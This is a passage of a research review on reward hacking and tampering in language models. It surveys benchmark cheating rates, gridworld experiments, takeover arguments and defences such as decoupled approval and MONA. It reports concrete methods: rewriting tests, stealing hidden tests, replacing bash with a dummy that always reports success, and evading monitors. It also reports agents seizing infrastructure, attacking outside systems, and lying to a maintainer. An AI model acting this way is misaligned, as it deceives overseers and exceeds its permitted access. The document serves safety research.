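Copying a reference model instead of training one exploits a weak test. The scorer correctly measures that the script is fast and the resulting model is good, but no training has taken place.

Many of the cases from 2026 involve stolen answers or hidden tests. Rogero cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using various methods to try to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and on another task extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working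 one out.

A model that could rewrite the scorer could pass any task, even one that nobody has solved, whereas stealing an answer works only if someone already has it. But reading the hidden tests requires some of the same access as changing them, so these cases suggest that models can sometimes get access to the scorer.

Developers' figures often combine several kinds of cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on tasks with no legitimate solution.

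| Tasks and prompt | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, no instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Same problems, told not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, neutral prompt | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Same tasks, told not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every row and responded better to the instruction not to cheat. On computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more when given that instruction. These rates count altered scorers together with other hacks and come from tasks that can only be passed by cheating, so they don't measure how often either model tampers in ordinary work.

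OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a chance to exploit the evaluation system itself. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model attacks a vulnerable program to retrieve a secret string. It then planted a second copy of the string in a nearby service that was out of bounds. To get that copy, a model had to exploit a flaw in the service, which took substantial effort but less than solving the assigned problem.

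At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards and chose problems likely to provoke cheating, so the 55.4% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in normal use.

Astra's result of zero is encouraging but covers only this narrow kind of opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a simulated test in which Astra worked on other difficult cybersecurity tasks and internet access had apparently been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and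 the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

Even a successful attack on the planted service would have stolen a secret without changing the scorer. Among the evaluations that report what the model did, the clearest examples of a model altering a scorer or its records are the edited reward file and McKee-Reid and colleagues' checklist.

### Tampering with tomatoes

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested for tampering in a much simpler setting. They adapted nine small grid environments built in 2017 to study the safety of reinforcement learning. The model sees the grid as text and chooses a move at each step. In five of the environments, the reward the agent receives (the observed reward) can differ from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted.

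Three environments are especially relevant here:

- In Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make all the plants *look* watered, which raises its observed reward.
- In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It should complete laps but can step back and forth over one tile instead.
- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid it either way.

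Only Tomato Watering involves tampering. Its bucket falsifies the scorer's input, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but leaves the scoring code unchanged. Boat Race and Absent Supervisor test whether the agent exploits a weak reward.

Four models played without any training on the environments, in episodes of up to 50 steps. Their prompts didn't explain the goal or the reward. The table gives the average observed reward, then the hidden reward.

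| Model | Tomato Watering | Boat Race | Absent Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 / 3.6 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 14.8 / 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 / 3.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 28.1 / 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 / 5.0 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 22.5 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 / 3.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |

In Tomato Watering, three of the models earned more observed than hidden reward, which Çağatan and Zhao interpret as consistent with exploiting the observations. But a model that didn't know the goal could have used the bucket by accident. Similarly, in an environment with an off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the switch for an item to collect and walked straight into it. The tomato scores are also far below the estimated maximum observed reward of about 55, so the models probably didn't rely on the bucket for long.

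Evidence of deliberate exploitation is also weak in Boat Race. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow tile, even after noting the repetition in its reasoning. This strategy failed at the intended task of completing laps, and it also earned less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did complete them.

The researchers also checked whether the missing goal explained the low scores in Boat Race. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking had achieved without being told.

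### What training did in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The four training environments included Boat Race and Absent Supervisor but not Tomato Watering. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training reinforces an exploit of a weak reward, but it doesn't test whether training reinforces tampering.

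Before training, models of all four sizes scored near the minimum, and any gap between observed and hidden reward was smaller than after training. After training in Absent Supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter model earned an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of its three runs. The 14-billion model earned about 40 observed and 25 hidden, a gap of about the same size. In Boat Race, both models learned to step back and forth, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

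The researchers tried several standard fixes:

- **Finer credit for each step.** They compared actions taken from the same state, so that training could distinguish useful moves from useless ones within an episode. The results did not change.
- **A prompt to explore.** The model explored more at first, but adopted the shortcut in Absent Supervisor once it had found it.
- **A longer history.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help it abandon the exploit.
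- **A bonus for varied output.** A small entropy bonus had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. In their view, the models are competent enough to find a nearby reward at once, so they never discover the better strategy. The results from Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, fit this explanation. The smaller models learned to walk into the water because dying quickly lost less reward than wandering, while one run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum.

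Poor exploration is a less convincing explanation for the other two environments. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is away, so a model that explored both paths should still choose it. In Boat Race, the trained models earned about 22 by stepping back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 by completing laps. Even if the smaller models had discovered laps, training would have favoured them only slightly.

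### Scores that update the weights

Rogero reproduces excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI models that decided to hack their rewards during training. One model planned to skip the real work because the tests checked only a return value, another to read a value from the test, and a third to make a verification function always return true. The third plan would be reward tampering if the function belonged to the scorer, but it would only exploit a weak test if the function was part of the program the model had to write.

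The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Another Claude model reviewed samples from every step of reinforcement learning. It looked for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and judged whether each attempt earned reward.

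In a large family of coding environments, cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were much more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of these models, the reviewer flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Most attempts apparently failed, though the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same environments. Both sets concern stolen answers and hidden tests, so neither measures how often models tampered with their reward.

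Anthropic found more serious problems in computer-use tasks, where the model operates a graphical desktop inside a container (an isolated computing environment). Some of these tasks began at a login screen without giving the model a password, and training rewarded the model for guessing one or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys. Models also searched for answer files and tampered with the container's infrastructure. An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it.

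The behavior carried over to new tasks. In containers that had not shown the login problem during training, every Claude model tested tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20%. In a broader test on unfamiliar computer-use tasks, its reward hacking rate was around 15%. Anthropic has temporarily removed the affected environments from future runs. It missed the problem partly because it had tested the environments with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks.

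The infrastructure tampering is probably the closest of these cases to altering a real training signal. A program outside the container often computes the reward, but it may read files or test results from inside, which a model could change even if it can't reach the program. Anthropic doesn't say whether the tampering changed a score in this way or only helped the model get past an obstacle, and it gives no separate rate for such cases.

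According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the system, then reached the internet and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero argues that continuing to train on successful hacking reinforced it. He describes models controlling infrastructure during training, but doesn't describe them changing the reward itself.

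There is good evidence that real training has rewarded cheating, and some evidence that models have interfered with the systems around their tasks. None of these sources documents a model in an ordinary training run rewriting the code or records that determine its reward and then learning from the false score. Africa and Ting's models controlled a signal that updated their weights, but they did so by giving themselves high grades, which the experiment allowed, and they altered no code.

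The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that such tampering is rare. Anthropic notes that automated reviewers often can't tell what counts as a hack in complex computer-use tasks. If a model altered its score without leaving an obvious trace, reviewers could therefore believe it had completed the task.

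## Do models come to pursue the reward itself?

There is little evidence that ordinary training makes reward a language model's main goal. Training can teach a model to pursue a score it can see, and models that learn to hack some tasks also hack similar ones. But a collection of learned tricks explains most of the experimental results so far at least as well as a general drive for reward does.

Suppose two models both edit the test file whenever they get stuck. The first does so because the edit earned reward many times before, and each update made it more likely. The second represents the score, predicts that the edit will raise it, and edits the file for that reason. Both earn the same reward, so they are hard to tell apart during training. In their work on hidden incentives, Krueger and colleagues say that a learner pursues an incentive if it performs the behaviour, which both models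 do.

Hacking could also change the character that a model takes on. A model that has learned to act like a cheat might lie or sabotage even where it has nothing to gain. The three explanations predict different behavior once conditions change, although more than one could be true of the same model.

| Change | Learned habit | Pursuit of reward | Change of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward moves to a different action | Repeats the old action | Takes the new one | No clear prediction |
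| A new task has an unfamiliar flaw | Misses it | Looks for it | May exploit it |
| No score is at stake | No misconduct | No misconduct | Misconduct |

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one.

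His main example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time the AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computation that led to it, which is probably about the trash and the can. The AI may later learn that the button causes the updates. But training has never reinforced acting *in order to* get updates, so knowing this gives the AI no reason to seize the button. If the AI has come to care about clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

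One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it did not produce animals that aim at it. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks these proofs are irrelevant in practice, because an AI that explored as thoroughly as they require, trying every action at least once, would quickly kill itself.

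Hackable training weakens this reply to the selection argument, because every successful hack earns reward without solving the task. Suppose a model earns reward on 100 coding tasks by solving 60 and cheating on the other 40, each in a different way. Solving tasks earns only 60 of the rewards, while getting the grader to report a pass earns all 100. A model could also earn all 100 by solving tasks and using 40 separate tricks, but it would have to learn each trick. So one might expect varied hacks to push a model towards the general goal of getting the grader to report a pass.

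Language models also differ from the trash-collecting AI in that they learn about reinforcement learning from text before they undergo it. They may already reason about what a grader will accept, and an update can strengthen that reasoning. Turner said he had not yet analysed pretrained language models. He also expected intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, as a secondary motive, and noted that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward because such thoughts would be useful in every task.

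### Systems that plan

A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE. Other systems can be designed to aim at reward. For example, a planner may predict the reward for each possible plan and choose the plan with the highest prediction. If it predicts 0.6 for fixing a program and 1 for deleting the tests, it deletes the tests, even if it has never done so before. With REINFORCE, a policy can't learn to delete tests until it has deleted some in a rollout.

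*When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a reply in which the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post is a request for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are.

Language models have features of both kinds of system. Developers mostly train them with policy-gradient methods, but a model can also plan in its context window by listing ways to pass the tests and choosing the one most likely to work. It can then find a hack that appeared in no earlier rollout, and if the hack succeeds, the training update reinforces both the hack and the planning.

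A plan like this still doesn't show what the model is ultimately pursuing. *Two notions of a goal* separates the success metric that shapes an agent from the target states it acts to bring about. If an agent stops learning when it is deployed, the metric no longer shapes it, but it still pursues its target states. A deployed language model would therefore pursue reward only if training had made reward, or something like it, one of those targets.

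Writers who say that a policy maximises reward often mean only that training pushes it to do so. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), for example, treats the verifier, the reward model and any monitor of the model's reasoning as a single reward function, which the policy maximises because developers train it to. This description is a good guide to where hacks will appear, whether or not the model represents reward.

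### An agent that infers its goal from reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches the much more worrying conclusion that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes may have an incentive to take control of its reward signal. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and it has to work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the signal itself, which would give it a reason to control the signal. No observation can refute this conclusion, because a signal was sent every time the agent received a reward.

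It doesn't need to be confident. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, and the agent gives probability p to the hypothesis that only the message counts. It can test this by spending one step on interfering with the message, which earns 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can keep interfering for the rest of its N steps. The test is worthwhile if

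p × N × 0.2 > (1 − p) × 0.8

p needs to be only about 0.4% for an agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it, but above 80% for an agent that cares about a single step. This helps explain why Cohen and colleagues include myopia among the remedies they discuss.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and language models fit some better than others. One is that the agent treats reward as information about its goal and plans accordingly. Ordinary training usually doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the model never sees its reward.

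The agent must also lack a strong prior belief in the goal its designers intended. A language model does have other evidence about that goal, from the user's request and from vast amounts of writing about what people want. That should lower p, but with a long enough horizon even a very small p is enough.

The argument also assumes that the AI can interfere with its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that this assumption fails for an AI with a restricted set of actions, but that internet access could give it many more. Some models have taken control of infrastructure during training, which suggests the assumption is becoming easier to satisfy.

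Finally, the agent must be able to defeat anyone who tries to stop it. Towards AI's summary states this assumption in terms of games, saying that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one if winning is possible. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. That may follow for a sufficiently advanced agent, but we can't infer from it when, or whether, language models will become one.

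Turner accepts that an ideal reward maximiser like AIXI would wirehead. The disagreement is about whether training produces anything similar, and settling this requires experiments.

### A payoff the model can see

Many deployed agents can see a measure of their success, such as an account balance or a performance dashboard. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, tested what happens when reinforcement learning rewards a model for following such a display. They built a synthetic environment called MoneyWorld and trained some policies with the payoff visible and others with it hidden.

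The policies that had seen the display pursued the payoff in kinds of task they had not trained on, at the expense of the real task. When Che and Wu rewrote the display, these policies switched to the new target. Policies that had never seen a display behaved honestly.

The effect also overrode the model's safety training. Che and Wu had used only harmless money tasks, but when a dashboard showed a reward for an unsafe action, the model abandoned the safe action it otherwise always took. It returned to the safe action once they hid the dashboard. The result held across model sizes and families.

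Of the experiments here, this is the best evidence that a model can learn to pursue a payoff. The policies followed the display to a new target, which they would not have done out of fixed habit. The behavior also disappeared when the display was removed, which should not have happened if the model's character had changed in general. The policies gave up the task for the payoff, as a reward optimizer would under Turner's definition.

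However, the number on the dashboard isn't necessarily the reward that updates the weights. Training rewarded the model for following the dashboard, so the model may have learned a rule such as "do whatever the dashboard rewards", much as it learns to follow instructions. Researchers could test this by telling the model that its reward now comes from somewhere else and seeing whether it still follows the dashboard. The original experiment shows that developers can create this kind of pursuit, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does.

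An experiment with much simpler agents fits Turner's account better. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes agents that earned reward for satisfying simulated needs and could also take an easy action that reset those needs. They learned to press the reset and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more reward. So they were repeating an action that had been rewarded rather than maximising reward. The language models that stepped back and forth in Boat Race made a similar mistake, since completing laps would have earned slightly more.

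### Training on many kinds of hack

If varied hacks do push a model towards reward as a general goal, training on a wide range of them should show it. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on many coding environments with exploitable flaws. They didn't tell the models about the flaws. Both models learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking.

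The hacks included reading the expected outputs from the test files, overwriting the tests, and precomputing answers before a timer started. In one environment, many tests were hard to overwrite or special-case, so Yudelson and Ivanov expected that evading them would take some real reasoning. GPT-OSS instead learned to replace bash, the program that ran its commands, with a dummy that always reported success. This is reward tampering in the narrow sense, and here the false score did update the weights. But the researchers had built the environments for hacking, so the result doesn't show how often models tamper in ordinary training.

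The trained models also hacked more on tasks they had not seen before. In one new task, the model could speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than it was supposed to have. It hacked this task increasingly often as training went on, mostly by computing the long calculations in advance, a method the researchers hadn't expected.

On other tasks, the models did worse than a determined reward-seeker would. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, or misjudged what the task would reward. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system for the file containing the reward function. It usually didn't look, although it exploited the file successfully the few times it did.

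Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of hacks and a weak drive to use them. That seems right, and it means variety alone didn't produce the general goal one might expect from the selection argument. The training may have been too short or too narrow, since nearly all the tasks involved software. A small penalty on long responses may also have discouraged the models from searching.

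Smaller models may not get even this far. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly told to look for hacks. The effect was also small in the earlier experiment, where training that began with flattery led to tampering with a reward file.

### From hacking to other misconduct

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Yudelson and Ivanov recount the original example, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and the models' answers began to include malicious advice and claims that humans should be enslaved.

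In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking could have a similar effect in models trained on its own coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) on difficult programming problems. Three hacks always worked, including exiting the program before the tests could check anything.

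The models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. For some, the prompt described the hacks but told the model not to use them. The researchers first trained the others on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, such as fake blog posts and news articles, and then left the hacks out of the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the researchers ran six tests of misconduct on the models. The table shows the share of misaligned responses in some of the more misaligned runs.

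| Model and source of information | All six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |

The first column is consistent with a simple average of the six tests. In the run with the highest figure, the six results add up to 77 percentage points. Framing a colleague accounts for 65 of those points, and the other five tests average only 2.4%. A general change in the model's character should have affected more of the tests.

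Hacking also wasn't the only possible cause. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the synthetic documents increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning. A comparison run of Olmo 7B, which had no opportunity to hack, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the 12.8% figure makes the rise in that model look more certain than it is. The increase in Olmo 32B was clearer because that model was significantly more misaligned than its own comparison run.

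Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broader misconduct, even though they used essentially the same six tests. Misconduct scores were close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor at both points. Partway through training, they also told the model that hacking was a sign of a broken, misaligned model and that it must never hack. The model briefly hacked less, then went back to hacking without ever mentioning the instruction. Learning to ignore the warning did not make it misbehave elsewhere.

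Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour, so they were not immune. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text that somebody else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does. A commenter on their post suggested that the character a model starts with may therefore matter more in reinforcement learning.

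Fine-tuning a model on mild hacks can also lead it to commit worse ones. In a 2025 experiment that Yudelson and Ivanov describe, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which an assistant hacked its reward. The models then hacked new tasks, including some that were more realistic and some that allowed more egregious hacks. Only some of the models became misaligned in other ways. The worse hacks could come from either a broad habit of hacking or pursuit of reward, while the other misconduct is better evidence that the models' character changed.

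Hacking may spread to other misconduct less often than published results suggest. Another commenter knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to teach hacking. A third, from an OpenAI team, described a model that "generally seemed pretty reward seeker-y" but never adopted a misaligned persona in the team's tests. If that description is right, a model can start to pursue reward without becoming broadly malicious.

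Researchers can't always read a model's motives in its reasoning. When Golechha and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty, some learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly. Broader misconduct was more common without the penalty, when the models reasoned openly about hacking. The researchers suggest that models that hack without mentioning it may have memorised the trick, which would make it a habit.

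### Warnings and recent incidents

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the reasoning behind the warning, which is that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading.

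Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in control and people are unable to stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

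His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code to a public software project during a safety evaluation. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied and invented another user to support its request. No reward was updating the model during the evaluation. The agent pursued its assigned task with no regard for the people it affected. Training on scores might well encourage that behavior, but the agent did not try to obtain a score for its own sake.

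Anthropic interprets four other incidents in this narrower way. In each, Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises that had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In reruns, it continued even when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

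That is only a weak reason to doubt that these models were pursuing reward. In such an exercise, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, and finding it would also earn a high score. A model trying only to complete the task could therefore have made the same attacks as one trying only to get a high score.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favour this conduct without any ultimate desire for reward. Suppose success earns 1, breaking a safety rule raises the chance of success from 20% to 70%, and a monitor that catches the violation deducts 2. Breaking the rule pays if

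0.5 > 2 × P(caught)

so the monitor has to catch more than a quarter of violations to make obedience worthwhile. Below that, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle, and further training can make the model better at evading the monitor. Baum adds that a model might learn to obey only in situations that look like alignment training.

The same analysis predicts that training can favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward never depends on the reasoning. Anthropic's evidence only partly supports this. The company found biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise during training, and later models showed less of it.

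Some researchers now consider a wider family of motives than reward-seeking alone. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* defines a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode. Other AIs might want each of their actions reinforced, or want developers to deploy them whatever reward they get. The essay calls all of these fitness-seekers and argues that such goals are plausible because they are simple and fit many kinds of training, though it describes much of its analysis as speculation.

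A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, a later defence of Turner's position, similarly thought that the evidence so far counts against models being pure reward optimizers, but suggests that reinforcement learning could make sufficiently capable models at least partly fitness-seeking. This seems a fair reading, since models readily learned to follow a visible payoff but made only limited efforts to find new exploits elsewhere.

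A fall in cheating would not show whether models pursue the reward itself. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model would cheat less if it had stopped pursuing a high score, but also if it still pursued one strongly and expected to be caught.

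## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable defence is to compute the reward from something the model cannot change, such as an existing document, a proof checker or a locked set of tests, but many tasks have no such check. For those tasks, developers can change how training uses the flawed signal or penalise the hacks they detect. In experiments these measures often reduce hacking, but most also reduce performance somewhat, and each misses some kinds of hack.

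Most of these defences change what training rewards, so developers can use them without knowing whether a model pursues reward itself or only repeats tricks that earned it.

### Rewards the model cannot touch

Reinforcement pre-training has the same protection as ordinary pretraining because it also uses text that already exists. The model reads part of a real document, writes out some reasoning and predicts the next token. In the simplest version, it gets a reward only if the prediction matches the document. Filling its reasoning with easily predicted text doesn't change the token it has to predict.

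In the earlier example with two equally common openings, a model that answers A with probability q is right with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is always ½, so it gains nothing by favouring the easier documents. The reward still distorts the model's probabilities, because it favours always naming the most likely token. If one token follows 70% of the time and another 30%, a model that always names the first is right 70% of the time, while one that matches the true frequencies is right only 58% of the time. Log loss would have favoured the true frequencies.

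For tasks other than prediction, Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on known answers, on running code and on acceptance by a formal checker. They warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so confident wording has no effect. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the developers intended, and a model that also writes the statement could write an easier one. Someone also has to put the problem into formal language, which is impractical for most work outside mathematics and software.

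Tests require fewer resources, but locking the test file isn't always enough. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game in which they had to reach a target using each of several numbers once. The problem and the test were in separate files, and the models could rewrite both. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first learned from another model's solutions, ended up cheating on 96% of the problems, almost always by altering the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained only with reinforcement learning, cheated on 61%. It always changed the target to match an expression it could compute, so a read-only test file would not have stopped it. The developer would also have to check the answer against a stored copy of the problem.

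A model can also cheat without tampering with any files, by writing code that works only on the tests it can see. After training on the arithmetic game, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did this on ordinary programming problems in 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 4%. Hidden tests would catch most of these solutions, as long as the model can't find and read the tests.

### Grading an action the model did not take

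Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider agents whose actions can corrupt any feedback they receive. Their remedy is to grade one action while the agent carries out another:

1. The policy samples an action and carries it out.
2. The policy independently samples another action, called the query, which it doesn't carry out.
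3. An overseer rates how good the query would be in that situation, including its long-term effects.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to the rating that arrives.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating given at that step. With ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1. If a decoupled agent tampers 10% of the time, the average rating of both queries rises by 1, so "work" averages 2 and "tamper" averages 1. The difference is still 1, as it would be without tampering, so training still favours work.

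More generally, if tampering adds an amount c that doesn't depend on the query, its average contribution to the update is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(query)] = 0

The second factor is zero because probabilities must sum to 1, so an equal push on every action cancels out.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could move the blocks.

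| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement came from approval itself rather than decoupling. The two approval agents in the table used policy gradients, while the ordinary agent used Q-learning. When all three used Q-learning, tampering fell from 78% to 26% with approval and to 12% with decoupled approval.

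The detector missed none of the tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to get past it.

The approval ratings came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment assumed an excellent overseer. A human overseer would have to rate actions without ever seeing their results, and training took roughly 100 million steps.

Decoupling also fails when tampering raises the rating of only the action that tampers. This is a serious gap for language models rated by a judge. If an answer contains an instruction to the judge, the judge reads it when rating that answer, even if the model never delivered the answer. Decoupling should help more when one action corrupts the scorer for everything that follows, as when a coding agent alters a shared grading program.

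### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that plans ahead could also use its current reward function to score every plan, including plans that would change that function. Everitt and Hutter call this current-reward-function optimisation. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Suppose one plan delivers a diamond, and another rewrites the function to return 100 without delivering anything. An agent that predicts its future observed reward prefers the rewrite, but an agent that applies its current function scores the rewrite 0 and delivers the diamond.

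A theoretical analysis of incentives supports this method, but the method has two important gaps. First, the current function may be wrong, in which case the agent will pursue the wrong goal. Second, the agent may have a reason to stop its developers from correcting the function, because the corrected agent would choose plans that the current function rates as worse. Everitt and Hutter count blocking such corrections as tampering too. Feeding false information to an unchanged function is a separate problem that needs its own remedy.

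A language model trained with REINFORCE or GRPO doesn't apply an explicit reward function to its plans, so developers can't use the method directly. The nearest equivalent for a coding model is to save a copy of the tests before the model starts and run that copy on the finished program, so that rewriting the tests during the task doesn't change the score.

### Limiting optimisation to one step

Some hacks need preparation, such as writing easy tests now and passing them later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to prepare by changing what each step gets credit for:

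ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval of each step on how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The model can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Thorough and trivial tests both get a reward of 0.9 for being valid. The code's reward is the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.5 for the thorough tests and 1 for the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds this to the reward for writing the tests, so thorough tests get 1.4 and trivial tests get 1.9. MONA leaves it out and gives both 0.9, so training no longer favours the trivial tests.

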